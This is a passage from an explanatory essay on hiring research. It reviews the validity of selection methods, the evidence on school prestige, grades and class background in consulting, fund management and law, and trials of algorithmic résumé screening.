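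To decide whether to change its rule, the firm has to look at the marginal candidates, those whom one rule would admit and another would reject. It is hiring 20 people from listed schools who will score 60, and rejecting 20 from elsewhere who would score 70. Swapping them would raise the average of all 90 hires from 72 to 74. Candidates from listed schools and from elsewhere would then face the same bar of 70, yet the hires from elsewhere would average 73 and those from listed schools 75. An observer might wrongly take this gap as a sign that the firm now favors outsiders.

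Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. It also affects tests for police bias that compare how often searches of different groups succeed. *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) analyzed 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the problem can make these tests misleading in practice. An employer can avoid it by comparing people who only just met its hiring standard, or by hiring some people its usual rule would reject, as employers have done in a few field experiments.

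### Sackett's reanalysis

For more than two decades, the standard summary of how well hiring methods work was a 1998 paper by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022, a team led by Paul Sackett reanalyzed the research and concluded that most methods predict performance less well than Schmidt and Hunter had reported. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two sets of estimates. Results vary between workplaces, so the last column gives a low-end figure that each method should exceed in about nine workplaces out of ten.

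| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers by a common standard. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful, as in law firms' informal conversations. Structured interviews have more than twice the average validity of unstructured ones. But the low-end validity of structured interviews is about the same as the average for unstructured ones, so a badly designed structured interview may be no improvement. The table doesn't include the case interview, which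 is partly a structured interview and partly a work sample.

Sackett's team accepted the formula for range restriction but objected that earlier researchers had applied the large correction from studies of applicants to studies of current employees as well. In the applicant studies, the employer uses test scores to decide whom to hire, and researchers later compare those scores with performance. Hiring on the test can greatly reduce the spread of scores, and these studies are usually the only ones that report by how much. About 80 percent of studies instead test current employees, whom the employer chose in some other way.

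Employees who weren't hired on a test may still differ widely in their scores on it. If a firm hired the top tenth of applicants on an interview that correlated 0.5 with the test, its hires' test scores would be about 89 percent as spread out as the applicants'. If it hired the top tenth on the test itself, they would be 41 percent as spread out. Sackett's team therefore didn't correct for this narrowing where they had no sound basis for estimating it, and accepted that some of their figures would be slightly too low.

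Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction, that is the question*, replied that a lack of data on range restriction doesn't mean there was no restriction. They cite research in which employees' scores on ability tests were on average about 70 percent as spread out as applicants'. They would estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national data, adjust it downward, and use that estimate to correct for range restriction. Ones and Viswesvaran, in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, also argue for correcting the employee studies.

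In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues cited a 1984 review of ability tests. The uncorrected validity was 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 when employers tested applicants but did not use the scores in hiring, and 0.26 when they did use the scores. This pattern is expected if hiring on the test is what restricts the range of scores. They also examined newer data on about 38,000 people from the government testing program that Hunter had used to estimate range restriction. Hunter's older data had implied that applicants' scores were 50 percent more spread out than employees', but the newer data implied a difference of only 6 percent.

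Sackett's side has the better evidence about the typical study. The critics' argument is stronger when an employer has already selected on the criterion or something close to it, as elite firms do with universities and grades. Chabris and Wai made a similar point about Google's staff.

The dispute continued in 2025. In *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) objected to comparing figures that include the correction with figures that do not, and to ranking methods, such as interviews, against qualities, such as ability, that an interview might itself measure. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) published a rebuttal in August, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*. A month later, six critics published another defence of ability tests, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and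 colleagues, 2025).

### Newer estimates for tests

Studies from this century put the validity of ability tests lower still. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2024) combined 153 samples totaling 40,740 people and found an average validity of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. Sackett's 2023 paper suggests that jobs have changed. Manufacturing work dominated the older studies, while employers now also judge people on teamwork, which depends less on ability.

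Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, offer another partial explanation for the low recent figures, based on 649 results from four periods. More people now have degrees, and employers use degrees as a stand-in for ability, so applicants for a given job differ less in ability than they used to. Steel and Fariborzi call this an "incredibly inefficient" way to assess ability. If their explanation is right, an employer that opened its applications to a wider range of universities might find that an ability test predicted performance better than before.

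An average across all jobs may also understate how well ability tests predict performance in demanding ones. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* objects that Sackett's team did not control for job complexity, and ability tests tend to predict better in complex work.

*What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (Van Iddekinge, Krivacek and colleagues, 2025) reports a validity of 0.30 for these tests, also lower than the 2022 figure. Validity was 0.36 for tests written for a specific job and 0.47 for tests that employers used in hiring or promotion.

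How much an ability test adds depends on what else the employer uses. When Sackett and colleagues dropped it from a set of six methods that included a structured interview, the validity of the set fell from 0.66 to 0.46 under the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the revised ones. They still see a use for ability tests where employers need a ready-made test for many applicants, or where they spend heavily on training, since ability has long been a very strong predictor of how well people learn. Work samples and job knowledge tests suit people who already know the job. Elite firms train nearly everyone they hire, so they have a better reason to test general ability than employers that need experienced staff.

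### What counts as good performance

Sackett and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to supervisors' ratings of overall performance, and a different measure of performance can give a very different result. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites a study of US Army soldiers in which ability correlated only 0.15 with a factor based on supervisors' and peers' ratings, but 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency, which combined ratings with knowledge tests and hands-on tasks. Part of the difference may arise because people who do well on one written test tend to do well on others.

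Researchers correct for random error in ratings by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Reliability averages about 0.61 for non-managers and 0.46 for managers, so the correction raises correlations by 28 and 47 percent. The correction can't remove a bias that supervisors share. Suppose half of a firm's staff went to prestigious universities, and supervisors rate them a fifth of a standard deviation higher than equally good colleagues. If prestige had no relation to the quality of the work, it would still have a correlation of 0.1 with the ratings.

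Other performance measures could favor the same people. The partners who decide on promotions may prefer people like themselves, as Rivera's interviewers did. A junior employee's output depends partly on which projects senior staff assign, so it could reflect the same preference. Client reactions could also be biased, since clients may prefer advisers from their own background.

### Grades and school prestige

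Grades predict performance modestly. *Making the grade?* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) found an average correlation of 0.21 with job performance, and in most settings it was between 0.04 and 0.37. The correlation with performance in training was higher, at 0.34, though only eight studies measured it. Grades had essentially no relation to turnover. Bock's description of grades as "worthless" is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it could be nearly true at a particular company.

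Grades predicted performance better when everyone in a study came from the same university or the same major, presumably because a given grade then meant the same thing for each person. This supports the consulting firms' practice of comparing applicants with their own classmates. The kind of course mattered even more. Grades from courses in the student's major, or from courses that graded behavior relevant to the future job, had validities in the 0.30s and 0.40s, as high as those of the better tests. Firms often use an overall grade average as a cutoff, which discards that information. *Making the Grade?* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the analysis, found that grades had become less predictive in recent years but attributed the decline to weaker study designs.

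Sackett's comparison of 25 predictors does not include school prestige, so the evidence on it comes from separate studies. According to an NZ Herald article on one of them, graduates of top universities performed somewhat better, partly because those universities choose from more applicants. To show how much prestige adds to grades, test results and structured interview scores as a predictor, a study would have to record all four for the same people.

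## How graduates of prestigious universities perform at work

Researchers have compared people from more and less prestigious universities in three kinds of work close to what elite firms do: consulting projects, investment management and law. They measured success differently in each field. A fund's returns don't depend on what anyone thinks of its manager, whereas a lawyer makes partner only if the existing partners agree. Favoritism could therefore explain a successful legal career more easily than it could explain high returns.

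### Student consultants

*The predictive power of university pedigree on the graduate's performance* (Taras, Gunkel and colleagues, 2021) covers 28,339 students from 294 universities in 79 countries. The students spent two months on consulting projects for real companies, working online in teams whose members lived in different countries. Their universities ranged from the top 10 to about 20,000th place in Webometrics, a worldwide ranking of more than 30,000 universities.

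Students from higher-ranked universities performed slightly better. Performance rose by 1.9 percent for every 1,000 places in the ranking, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and year of study. In an article for the NZ Herald, they put the performance gap between students from a top university and those from a "global average" one, 10,000 places lower, at 19 percent. Few employers choose between candidates whose universities are that far apart. If two applicants' universities are 200 places apart, the same rate implies a difference of about 0.4 percent, which is too small to matter in most hiring decisions.

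That last figure is right only if each place makes the same difference throughout the ranking. The gap between 1st and 200th could easily be larger than the gap between 10,001st and 10,200th, and a single average rate wouldn't show this. So the study is good evidence that rank matters a little across the world's universities, but weak evidence about choosing between graduates of Harvard and Michigan.

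The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because everyone at a university shares its rank. The comparison is effectively between 294 universities, with about 96 students each. Students at higher-ranked universities had better English and more international experience, both of which help in an international team. An employer that hires within one country would probably benefit less from these advantages.

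Some of the advantage came from selection, since students at higher-ranked universities scored higher on tests of general cognitive ability. They also knew more about the project's subject, wrote better technical and business prose, and were better at leading and coordinating a team. Motivation and work ethic did not differ by rank. A university might teach that knowledge and those skills, so Rivera's evaluators may have been wrong to think that elite universities teach nothing useful. But the researchers didn't follow students from the start of their degrees, and some may have written just as well before they arrived.

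Students from higher-ranked universities tended to concentrate on the task and neglect their colleagues. In some cases they were less friendly, got into more conflicts and identified less with the team. The data did not support the researchers' idea that colleagues might find these students arrogant, and the students tended to rate themselves more modestly than some of their peers did. Elite firms want both prestigious degrees and pleasant colleagues, but in this sample the two were slightly negatively related.

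The main weakness of the study is that its subjects were students. They had no salary or promotion at stake, no employer had trained them, and two months is a short time to judge their performance. But because no employer had selected them, unequal hiring standards could not distort the result.

Taras and colleagues also doubt that the extra performance is worth the extra pay. In the figures they cite, graduates of the top 10 American colleges earned an average of $72,160 early in their careers, 47 percent more than graduates of the colleges of the City University of New York. The pay gap matters less to an elite firm that pays all its new hires the same, unless recruiting more widely would let it pay everyone less.

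Mixing graduates of more and less prestigious universities can also make a team work less well. *Academic pedigree diversity and global virtual team dynamics and performance* (Pissaris, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied 490 teams of business students working on a consulting project. Teams with members from universities of differing prestige tended to split into subgroups. They had more personal conflict, understood their task less clearly and performed worse. These effects were weaker when members came from countries with better reputations.

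A team drawn entirely from state universities would avoid the problem just as well as one drawn entirely from elite universities, so this does not by itself favor hiring only from elite universities. Students who meet online for one project also have little time to get past first impressions, while elite firms train each class of new hires together for weeks.

Among professional investors, the result is the opposite. *Diverse Hedge Funds* (Lu, Naik and Teo, 2023) found that teams with varied educational backgrounds earned higher risk-adjusted returns than uniform teams. (Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for wealthy people and institutions.) The paper also examined managers who ran one fund alone and another with a team, to check that the varied teams did not just have better people. The two findings may not conflict, since colleagues can have very different educations and equally prestigious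 degrees.

### Fund managers

Investment funds suit this research because many have a single manager making the main decisions, and anyone can compare their results. Evidence from these funds favors prestige more than evidence from anywhere else. *Are Some Mutual Fund Managers Better Than Others?* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) compared the managers of mutual funds, which pool the savings of the general public, and measured the selectivity of each manager's college by its students' average SAT score.

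In the raw data, younger managers and those with MBAs also seemed to do better. Most of the MBA advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for risk and investment style, and much of the age difference came from lower fund expenses and the absence of failed funds in the data. The college advantage remained after these checks. *Are Some Mutual Fund Managers Better than Others?* (1997), NBER's summary of an earlier draft that used data from 1988 to 1994, gives the example of a Princeton graduate, who should beat a University of Florida graduate by 0.6 percentage points a year, or $1.2 million on a $200 million fund.

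Some of this advantage may come from the employer rather than the manager. Chevalier and Ellison warned that graduates of selective colleges might work for companies with stronger support staff, lower hidden costs, or pay that encourages more effort. A fund company that hired a Princeton graduate but offered none of these might not get the extra 0.6 points.

*Investing in Talents* (Li, Zhang and Zhao, 2011) also found that hedge fund managers from colleges with higher SAT scores earned higher returns, both before and after adjusting for risk. These managers also took fewer risks and attracted more money from investors. In the paper's example, a Yale graduate could expect returns 0.73 percentage points higher than a graduate of George Washington University, where the average SAT score was 200 points lower.

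Neither result depends on a supervisor's opinion of the manager, so both are more convincing than most evidence on hiring. But a college's average score is only a stand-in for whatever made its graduates successful, which could be their own ability, the teaching, or the people they met there.

Some evidence supports the last of these. Didisheim and Somoza, in *Information Pools and Insider Trading*, found that the returns of hedge fund managers from Columbia, Harvard, Pennsylvania, Stanford and New York University moved together unusually closely. They used an insider trading scandal to test the cause and connected the pattern to shared information. A study by the finance professor Hyuna Park, reported in Institutional Investor's *Ivy League Hedge Fund Managers Get Away With More*, offers similar evidence. According to Park, managers with prestigious degrees aren't necessarily smarter, but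 they use their networks and their universities' reputations to structure their funds better, which raises returns.

If contacts explain much of the advantage, investors in these funds still benefit from it. An ability test would not detect it, so an investment firm would have a reason to consider a candidate's university as well. But the advantage would not carry over to a job in which contacts don't help.

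### How a higher bar can reverse the comparison

Fund managers from wealthy families did worse than other managers, even though they have more of these advantages than anyone. In *Family Descent as a Signal of Managerial Quality*, Chuprinin and Sosyura used individual census records to find out how well off managers' parents had been. The United States keeps such records closed for 72 years, so the study covers only managers born in or before 1945. These 387 managers ran 619 American stock funds between 1975 and 2012.

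Managers from the richest fifth of these families trailed those from the poorest fifth by 1.36 percentage points a year, after adjusting for risk, the selectivity of the manager's college, the parents' education and the characteristics of the fund. That is about twice the 0.65 points a year by which the average manager in the sample trailed the fund's benchmark after fees. Even in the poorest fifth, the fathers' average income was at the 42nd percentile for American men. Most of the gap came from the weak results of managers from the richest families.

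Chuprinin and Sosyura explain the result with a simple model of entry into the profession. A candidate becomes a manager if

s + βw > γ

where s is skill, w is family wealth, β is how much wealth helps, and γ is the height of the bar. Suppose that skill is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among both rich and poor candidates, that the bar is 90, and that a rich family is worth 30 points. Poor candidates need a skill of more than 90 to get in, so those who succeed average 95. Rich candidates need only 60, so those who succeed average 80. The rich managers are worse at the job, although rich candidates were just as skilled as poor ones.

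Wealth probably also makes people more skilled, for example through better schooling. If it raised every rich candidate's skill by 10 points, the rich managers would average 85, still well below the other managers' 95. The two groups would be equally good only if wealth raised candidates' skill as much as it improved their chances of getting in at a given skill level.

Managers' later careers support this explanation. Good returns raised a manager's chance of promotion, but much less for managers from wealthy families. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of family wealth in the sample almost eliminated the link between performance and promotion. The performance gap was wider among managers who had gone to college far from home, where the distance would have discouraged poor students who doubted their ability. It was also wider among those who entered the industry when unemployment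 was high.

Managers from less wealthy families also seem to have worked harder. They traded more often and followed other investors less. But the performance gap did not shrink as they grew richer over their careers, so a greater need for money can't be the whole reason. Rule-breaking doesn't explain the gap either, since managers from the richest families were more likely to work at funds implicated in a 2003 scandal over illegal late trading.

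College selectivity had the opposite effect from family wealth. In the same data, each 10-percentile rise in a college's SAT rank added 0.21 percentage points a year. The average manager's college was at about the 82nd percentile, so moving to the top would add a little under 0.4 points, somewhat less than Chevalier and Ellison's gap between Princeton and Florida. Richer families sent their sons to more selective colleges, so a recruiter would usually have seen wealth and selectivity together. A fund company choosing between two Princeton graduates of that generation should have preferred the one from the poorer family.

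Unequal hiring standards could also affect the college results. If fund companies hired Princeton graduates more readily than Florida graduates, the Princeton graduates' advantage among all applicants may have been larger than 0.6 points. Either way, the averages don't show how the marginal candidates from the two universities compared.

These managers started work decades ago, and entry into the profession has changed since. *Race, Discrimination, and Hedge funds* (Lu, Naik and Teo) found a more recent pattern that looks similar. Funds run by members of ethnic minorities earned higher risk-adjusted returns, even though investors gave them less money to start with. A higher standard for minority managers entering the profession would explain this. But they had also attended more prestigious colleges and received more specialized training, which might explain it too and makes the result harder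 to interpret.

### Lawyers' schools and grades

In law, grades seem to matter more than the school. *The Secret of My Success* (Sander and Bambauer, 2012) compared how well school prestige, grades and social class predicted lawyers' earnings and whether they became partners at large firms. The data included a national survey of about 4,500 lawyers two to four years out of law school, and about 10,000 surveys that University of Michigan law graduates completed 15 years after graduating. Prestige helped, but law school grades were "decisively more important." Social class strongly affected who went to law school but predicted little about graduates' careers.

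Students who choose a more prestigious school usually get lower grades there, because their classmates are stronger. Sander and Bambauer concluded that applicants put far too much weight on prestige, and employers can make the same mistake. If grades matter more, a student near the top of a middling school may well be a better hire than a student near the bottom of a famous one. This supports the lawyer in Rivera's study who took top students from less prestigious schools seriously. The lawyer's colleagues may since have changed their minds. According to a passage from Sander and Bambauer's study quoted in National Jurist's *GPA determines your career success, study finds*, law firms now hire from dozens of schools.

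Sander and Bambauer found that law school grades partly reflect personal characteristics that test scores and college grades capture poorly. This may help explain why law school grades add so much even though law schools already select on those earlier credentials. *Essential Qualities of the Professional Lawyer* goes further and argues that the academic markers that get people into elite institutions predict very little about how well they will practice law. Both claims could be true if three years of legal study reveal persistence or interest that an entrance exam misses.

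The study's main weakness is that it measures earnings and partnership rather than the quality of a lawyer's work. Large firms hire on grades and pay more than other legal employers, so high grades could raise a lawyer's income by getting her a first job at one, even if she were no better at the work than a lawyer with lower grades. Partnership is somewhat better evidence because partners make the decision years later, after seeing her work, but they may also favor people like themselves.

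Researchers disagree about the effects of both school prestige and social class. Sander and Bambauer called Oyer and Schaefer's earlier estimate of how much an elite law school raises earnings "fundamentally flawed." *The Financial Rewards of Elite Status in the Legal Profession* (2018) found that lawyers who inherited cultural capital, meaning the knowledge, tastes and manners of a privileged upbringing, earned more from the start of their careers, and that the gap lasted.

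Better data from later rounds of the national survey that Sander and Bambauer used may help. The same lawyers were surveyed again in 2007 and 2012–13, and 2,035 of them answered all three times, according to Harvard Law School's *Taking the long view*.

### Class background in British firms

British researchers have obtained firms' own performance ratings, which come closer to measuring the work itself. The researchers compare employees by social background rather than by university, so their findings are better evidence about polish and fit than about prestige.

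*Socio-economic Background and Early Career Progression in the Law* (2018), by the social mobility research organization Bridge Group, covers more than 2,800 early-career lawyers at eight large firms. Fourteen percent of trainees from state schools received the highest performance ratings, compared with 8 percent of those from fee-charging independent schools. Among trainees who were the first in their family to attend university, 14 percent received the highest ratings, compared with 10 percent of other trainees.

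If ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the difference between 14 and 8 percent means that state-school trainees score about a third of a standard deviation higher on average. A randomly chosen state-school trainee would then outperform a randomly chosen trainee from the other group about 59 percent of the time. This difference is useful across a whole class of trainees, but it does little to predict how any one of them will perform.

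A higher bar for state-school applicants could again be the reason. Forty-six percent of these lawyers had attended independent schools, compared with 18 percent of pupils nationally in the last years of school. If the firms took confidence and manner as signs of talent, a state-school applicant would have needed to be better in other ways to get in. Bridge Group acknowledges limitations in the performance data, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

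Better performance at work did not lead to faster career progression. Lawyers who were the first in their family to attend university made up 30 percent of trainees but only 27 percent of associates, the next level up. State-school trainees were also slightly overrepresented among those who left, but they may not have chosen to leave. Of those who left, 88 percent of state-school trainees did so because their contract had ended, compared with 71 percent of those from independent schools.

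At more senior levels, studies no longer find a difference in performance by socio-economic background, but they still find one in how quickly people are promoted. Bridge Group (2020) found that lawyers from lower socio-economic backgrounds took a year and a half longer on average to become partners, with no evidence that they performed any differently. In finance, Bridge Group's *Who gets ahead and how?* examined 7,780 employees at eight organizations, three of them regulators. Employees from lower socio-economic backgrounds took 25 percent longer to move up through the grades, which performance could not explain because it had no statistical link to background.

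The finance result is consistent with equal performance, but it doesn't rule out a gap in either direction. Bridge Group notes that these organizations spread their performance ratings less widely than law firms did. If nearly everyone gets a similar rating, no statistical method will find a difference between groups, even if one exists.

The evidence for slower progress is stronger. Bridge Group's *New Progress Together research data published* (2025) covers more than 210,000 employees at 40 British financial firms and finds that those from lower socio-economic backgrounds take 16 percent longer to reach senior roles. The drop from the earlier study's 25 percent doesn't show improvement, because the two studies covered different organizations and measured progress differently.

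These results contrast with Shukla's from India, where graduates from disadvantaged castes were promoted more often than comparable colleagues, possibly because the British law firms set a higher bar for promotion as well as for hiring. An employer checking whether its interviewers set too high a bar for some groups should therefore look at the quality of people's work, because promotion decisions may involve the same mistake.

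### What tests and grades would already capture

How useful a university's name is to an employer depends on what else the employer can find out about the applicant. In law, a transcript seems to be more informative than the school's name. In software, interviewing.io found no significant difference between tiers of universities among students who had passed a short coding test. In consulting, the student projects suggest that the name partly reflects general ability, which a test can measure, and partly writing and subject knowledge, which a written exercise could show. Many consulting firms already have some of this information. The ones Manzi described asked for applicants' own SAT scores, so a college's average score could add only information that the applicant's score had missed.

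Fund management is the most likely exception, because contacts may help managers succeed. But none of the fund studies described here accounted for managers' own test scores or grades, which might explain some or all of the college advantage.

A calculation shows how little a university's prestige could add to a good ability test in predicting job performance. Sackett's revised estimate of the correlation between ability test scores and job performance is 0.31. Suppose that a test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80 percent of the variation in its scores reflects real differences in ability, and that prestige correlates 0.5 with true ability. If prestige predicts performance only because it reflects ability, it correlates about 0.17 with performance. The other rows assume that prestige also reflects something useful that the test misses.

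| Validity of prestige alone | Validity of the test alone | Validity of both together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

In the first row, the university's name improves prediction only in the third decimal place. The improvement in the last row is large enough to be useful, but it occurs only if prestige predicts performance almost as well as the test does. Adding grades or a structured interview would usually shrink the improvement further, because both would measure some of what the name reflects.

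An employer can look at a university's name for free, so even a small improvement in prediction may justify considering it, but not rejecting everyone from other universities. In the middle row, the best prediction gives the test almost 1.8 times as much weight as the name. An applicant who scores one standard deviation higher on the test than another is therefore the better choice, even if the other's university is 1.5 standard deviations more prestigious. A firm that interviews only at target schools would never see that applicant's score.

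## Trials that hired people the usual screen rejects

A firm can only find out how good its rejected applicants are by interviewing or hiring some of them. If it hires nobody from unlisted universities, correcting for range restriction can't replace this step, because the firm has no data on how people from those universities perform in the job.

The result also depends on which rejected applicants the firm hires. If a manager picks the most impressive ones, their success is weak evidence about the rest. Choosing at random avoids this problem and is most useful among marginal candidates. Such trials are rare, partly because few managers will let a researcher interfere with hiring.

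### An algorithm that overruled the recruiters

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a trial at a large multinational company that was hiring software engineers at one location. All the applicants had applied unprompted through the company's website, a route that elite consulting firms mostly ignore. Normally, experienced recruiters read each application and decided whom to interview.

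The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would get an offer. The algorithm used only résumé information, such as universities, grades, former employers, skills and choice of words. Over about a year it scored some 40,000 new applications and flagged about 800 people whose predicted chance of an offer was at least 10 percent. A random half got an interview automatically, while the other half went through the usual screening. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment, and the company's database made it look as if a recruiter had chosen everyone.

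When the decision was theirs, recruiters interviewed about 50 percent of the flagged applicants. Automatic interviews raised this to about 80 percent, and the rest had withdrawn. The extra 30 percent were therefore people whom the algorithm approved but the recruiters would have rejected, most often for a lack of qualifications. Dividing the extra offers by the extra interviews shows that 37 percent of these marginal candidates passed.

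The marginal candidates, whom the algorithm approved but the recruiters rejected, were 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates approved by both. If that is a relative difference, the latter group passed about 32 percent of the time; if it means percentage points, they passed 23 percent of the time. The marginal candidates were also 18 percent more likely to accept an offer, and 12 percent less likely to show evidence of competing offers when they negotiated pay. This fits Scheuer's model, in which a firm that judges people well can profitably hire those its competitors overlook.

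Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, as measured by the lines of code they added and deleted each day. The company did not reward programmers for these numbers, and colleagues reviewed all new code, so programmers had little reason to pad it. But a good programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines. The sample was also small, since Cowgill's figures imply about 120 marginal candidates, 44 offers and 39 hires. Random variation alone gives the hires' average a standard error of about 0.16 standard deviations, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger than the estimate.

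According to the paper's summary, the gains came from candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, particularly graduates of non-elite colleges and people without referrals, experience or typical credentials. The sections of the draft that should support this are blank, and Cowgill's CV (2026) does not list the paper among published work, submissions or work in progress. The finding about non-elite colleges is therefore less well supported than the overall result.

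Interviewers rated the algorithm's candidates higher on cultural fit and leadership than the recruiters' candidates, and about the same on general aptitude. Recruiters who reject unusual résumés to protect the firm's culture may therefore be turning away people their colleagues would have liked.

The algorithm had no information that the recruiters lacked. A formula with only a few variables could recover 70 to 90 percent of its benefit, which suggests that the recruiters mainly gave a few facts the wrong weight. The algorithm may still have penalized applicants from lesser-known universities, but it would help them as long as it penalized them less than the recruiters did. Cowgill found that the algorithm often helped applicants with a characteristic it counted against them, or hurt those with one it counted in their favor. The trial therefore supports giving credentials less weight than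 recruiters do, but it does not show that they are worthless.

Recruiters also deferred to the algorithm when they knew its recommendations. They agreed with 85 percent of them, excluding applicants who had withdrawn, compared with 60 percent when they judged applicants independently. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) similarly found, in a large experiment, that people screening résumés closely followed racially biased AI recommendations, whatever the direction or size of the bias. An employer therefore can't rely on human reviewers to notice when an algorithm has learned to favor the wrong applicants.

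### Why inconsistent decisions helped

The algorithm could easily have learned the recruiters' biases. Its training data counted everyone who had not received an offer as a failure, including people nobody had interviewed. If recruiters had always rejected graduates of a certain university, the algorithm would have learned to predict that its graduates never succeed.

Cowgill attributes the better outcome to noise, which is variation in decisions unrelated to the applicant's quality. A recruiter might be in a good mood, or an application might happen to reach a recruiter with unusual tastes. Noise gives interviews to some people who would usually be rejected, and their results enter the data.

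In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between one candidate from a favored group and one from an overlooked group. The overlooked candidate would pass the interview with probability p₁ and the favored candidate with a lower probability, p₀. Because of bias, the recruiter picks the overlooked candidate only a share q of the time, which is less than half. The records then show offers to overlooked candidates at a rate of qp₁ and to favored candidates at a rate of (1 − q)p₀. The algorithm always picks the group with the higher rate, so it corrects the bias only if:

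q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

The table applies this to some made-up pass rates.

| Pass rate, overlooked | Pass rate, favored | Recruiter picks overlooked | Recruiter's success rate | Algorithm picks | Algorithm's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 10% of the time | 24% | Favored | 20% |
| 60% | 20% | 30% of the time | 32% | Overlooked | 60% |
| 60% | 40% | 30% of the time | 46% | Favored | 40% |

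In the top row, the algorithm does worse than the biased recruiter because it eliminates the occasional lucky exception. The middle row has more exceptions, enough for the algorithm to detect that the overlooked candidates are better. The bottom row has just as many, but the difference in quality is too small for the algorithm to detect from them.

An algorithm therefore can't learn about candidates from unlisted universities if the firm never interviews any, but if recruiters make frequent, arbitrary exceptions, the firm's existing records can serve as a rough experiment. The exceptions must be arbitrary because if recruiters interviewed people from unlisted universities only when a partner vouched for them, the algorithm would expect too much of everyone else from those universities. Even very random screening won't correct the bias if the interviewers themselves mark the overlooked group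 down severely enough.

### A bonus for unfamiliar candidates

Employers can also explore deliberately. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this idea on applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The paper's 2024 version, which describes the firm's hiring in more detail, reports 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, and 90 percent of interviews still did not lead to a hire.

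An ordinary prediction algorithm uses past interviewees to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, then picks the applicants with the highest estimates. It learns little about kinds of people the firm has rarely interviewed, because it seldom picks them. The exploration algorithm adds a bonus for unfamiliarity:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B measures how far an applicant's characteristics differ from the average, and gives more weight to differences in characteristics that varied little among past interviewees. If applicants differed in only one yes-or-no characteristic, and few past interviewees had it, B for an applicant who had it would be roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of those interviewees. It would be about 0.2 after 25 such interviews and 0.05 after 400. The algorithm therefore scores each applicant by an optimistic estimate, close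 to the top of a 95 percent confidence interval. If unfamiliar candidates do well, their predicted chances rise, but if they do badly, the bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates and the algorithm stops choosing them.

Li and colleagues compared the two algorithms with the firm's recruiters, holding the number of interviews constant.

| Who chooses | Interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Female interviewees |
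|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9% | 34% |
| Ordinary prediction | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Exploration | 27% | 24% | 38% |

At these rates, the firm would need about 1,000 interviews to make 100 hires if recruiters chose the interviewees, 370 with exploration and 310 with ordinary prediction. Exploration probably did slightly worse than ordinary prediction because it tried some weaker candidates to learn about them. The comparison covered only 16 months, which left little time for that learning to improve later choices.

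The ordinary algorithm was only modestly accurate. Given one interviewee who was hired and one who was not, it ranked the hired one higher 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It could still do much better than the recruiters because their preferences among interviewees had almost no relation to who was eventually hired.

### How to judge people nobody interviewed

Li and colleagues only simulated the two algorithms' choices on past applications, so they had to estimate how the applicants whom recruiters had rejected would have done.

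They began with interviewed applicants, whose outcomes they knew. They ranked these people by the algorithm's score and by how strongly recruiters tended to favor similar applicants. Of those in the top half of only the recruiters' ranking, 7 percent were hired, compared with 17 percent of those in the top half of only the algorithm's. But this comparison leaves out anyone the recruiters had refused an interview, and the recruiters may have been good at eliminating the worst applicants.

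The estimates of 27 and 32 percent come from reweighting the interviewees to represent the whole pool. If applicants with a certain kind of résumé had a one-in-ten chance of an interview, each one interviewed counts as ten. This works only if the recruiters had no useful information that the data lacked. That is plausible, because they never met the applicants and saw mostly the same facts. But they saw the university's name, while the data recorded only broader categories, such as whether it ranked in the top 50. If recruiters were good at distinguishing between universities within those categories, the estimates are too favorable to the algorithms.

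The best evidence comes from the firm's random assignment of applications to recruiters. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 percent more applicants than one at the 25th. The stricter recruiters' interviewees were no more likely to be hired, although they should have been if recruiters could recognize quality. Li and colleagues then looked at applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Those with high scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired than those with low scores. This comparison comes close to a real trial, but only for borderline applicants, so it is better evidence for using an algorithm to decide close cases than for the claim that hiring rates would almost triple.

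### Interviews without a résumé screen

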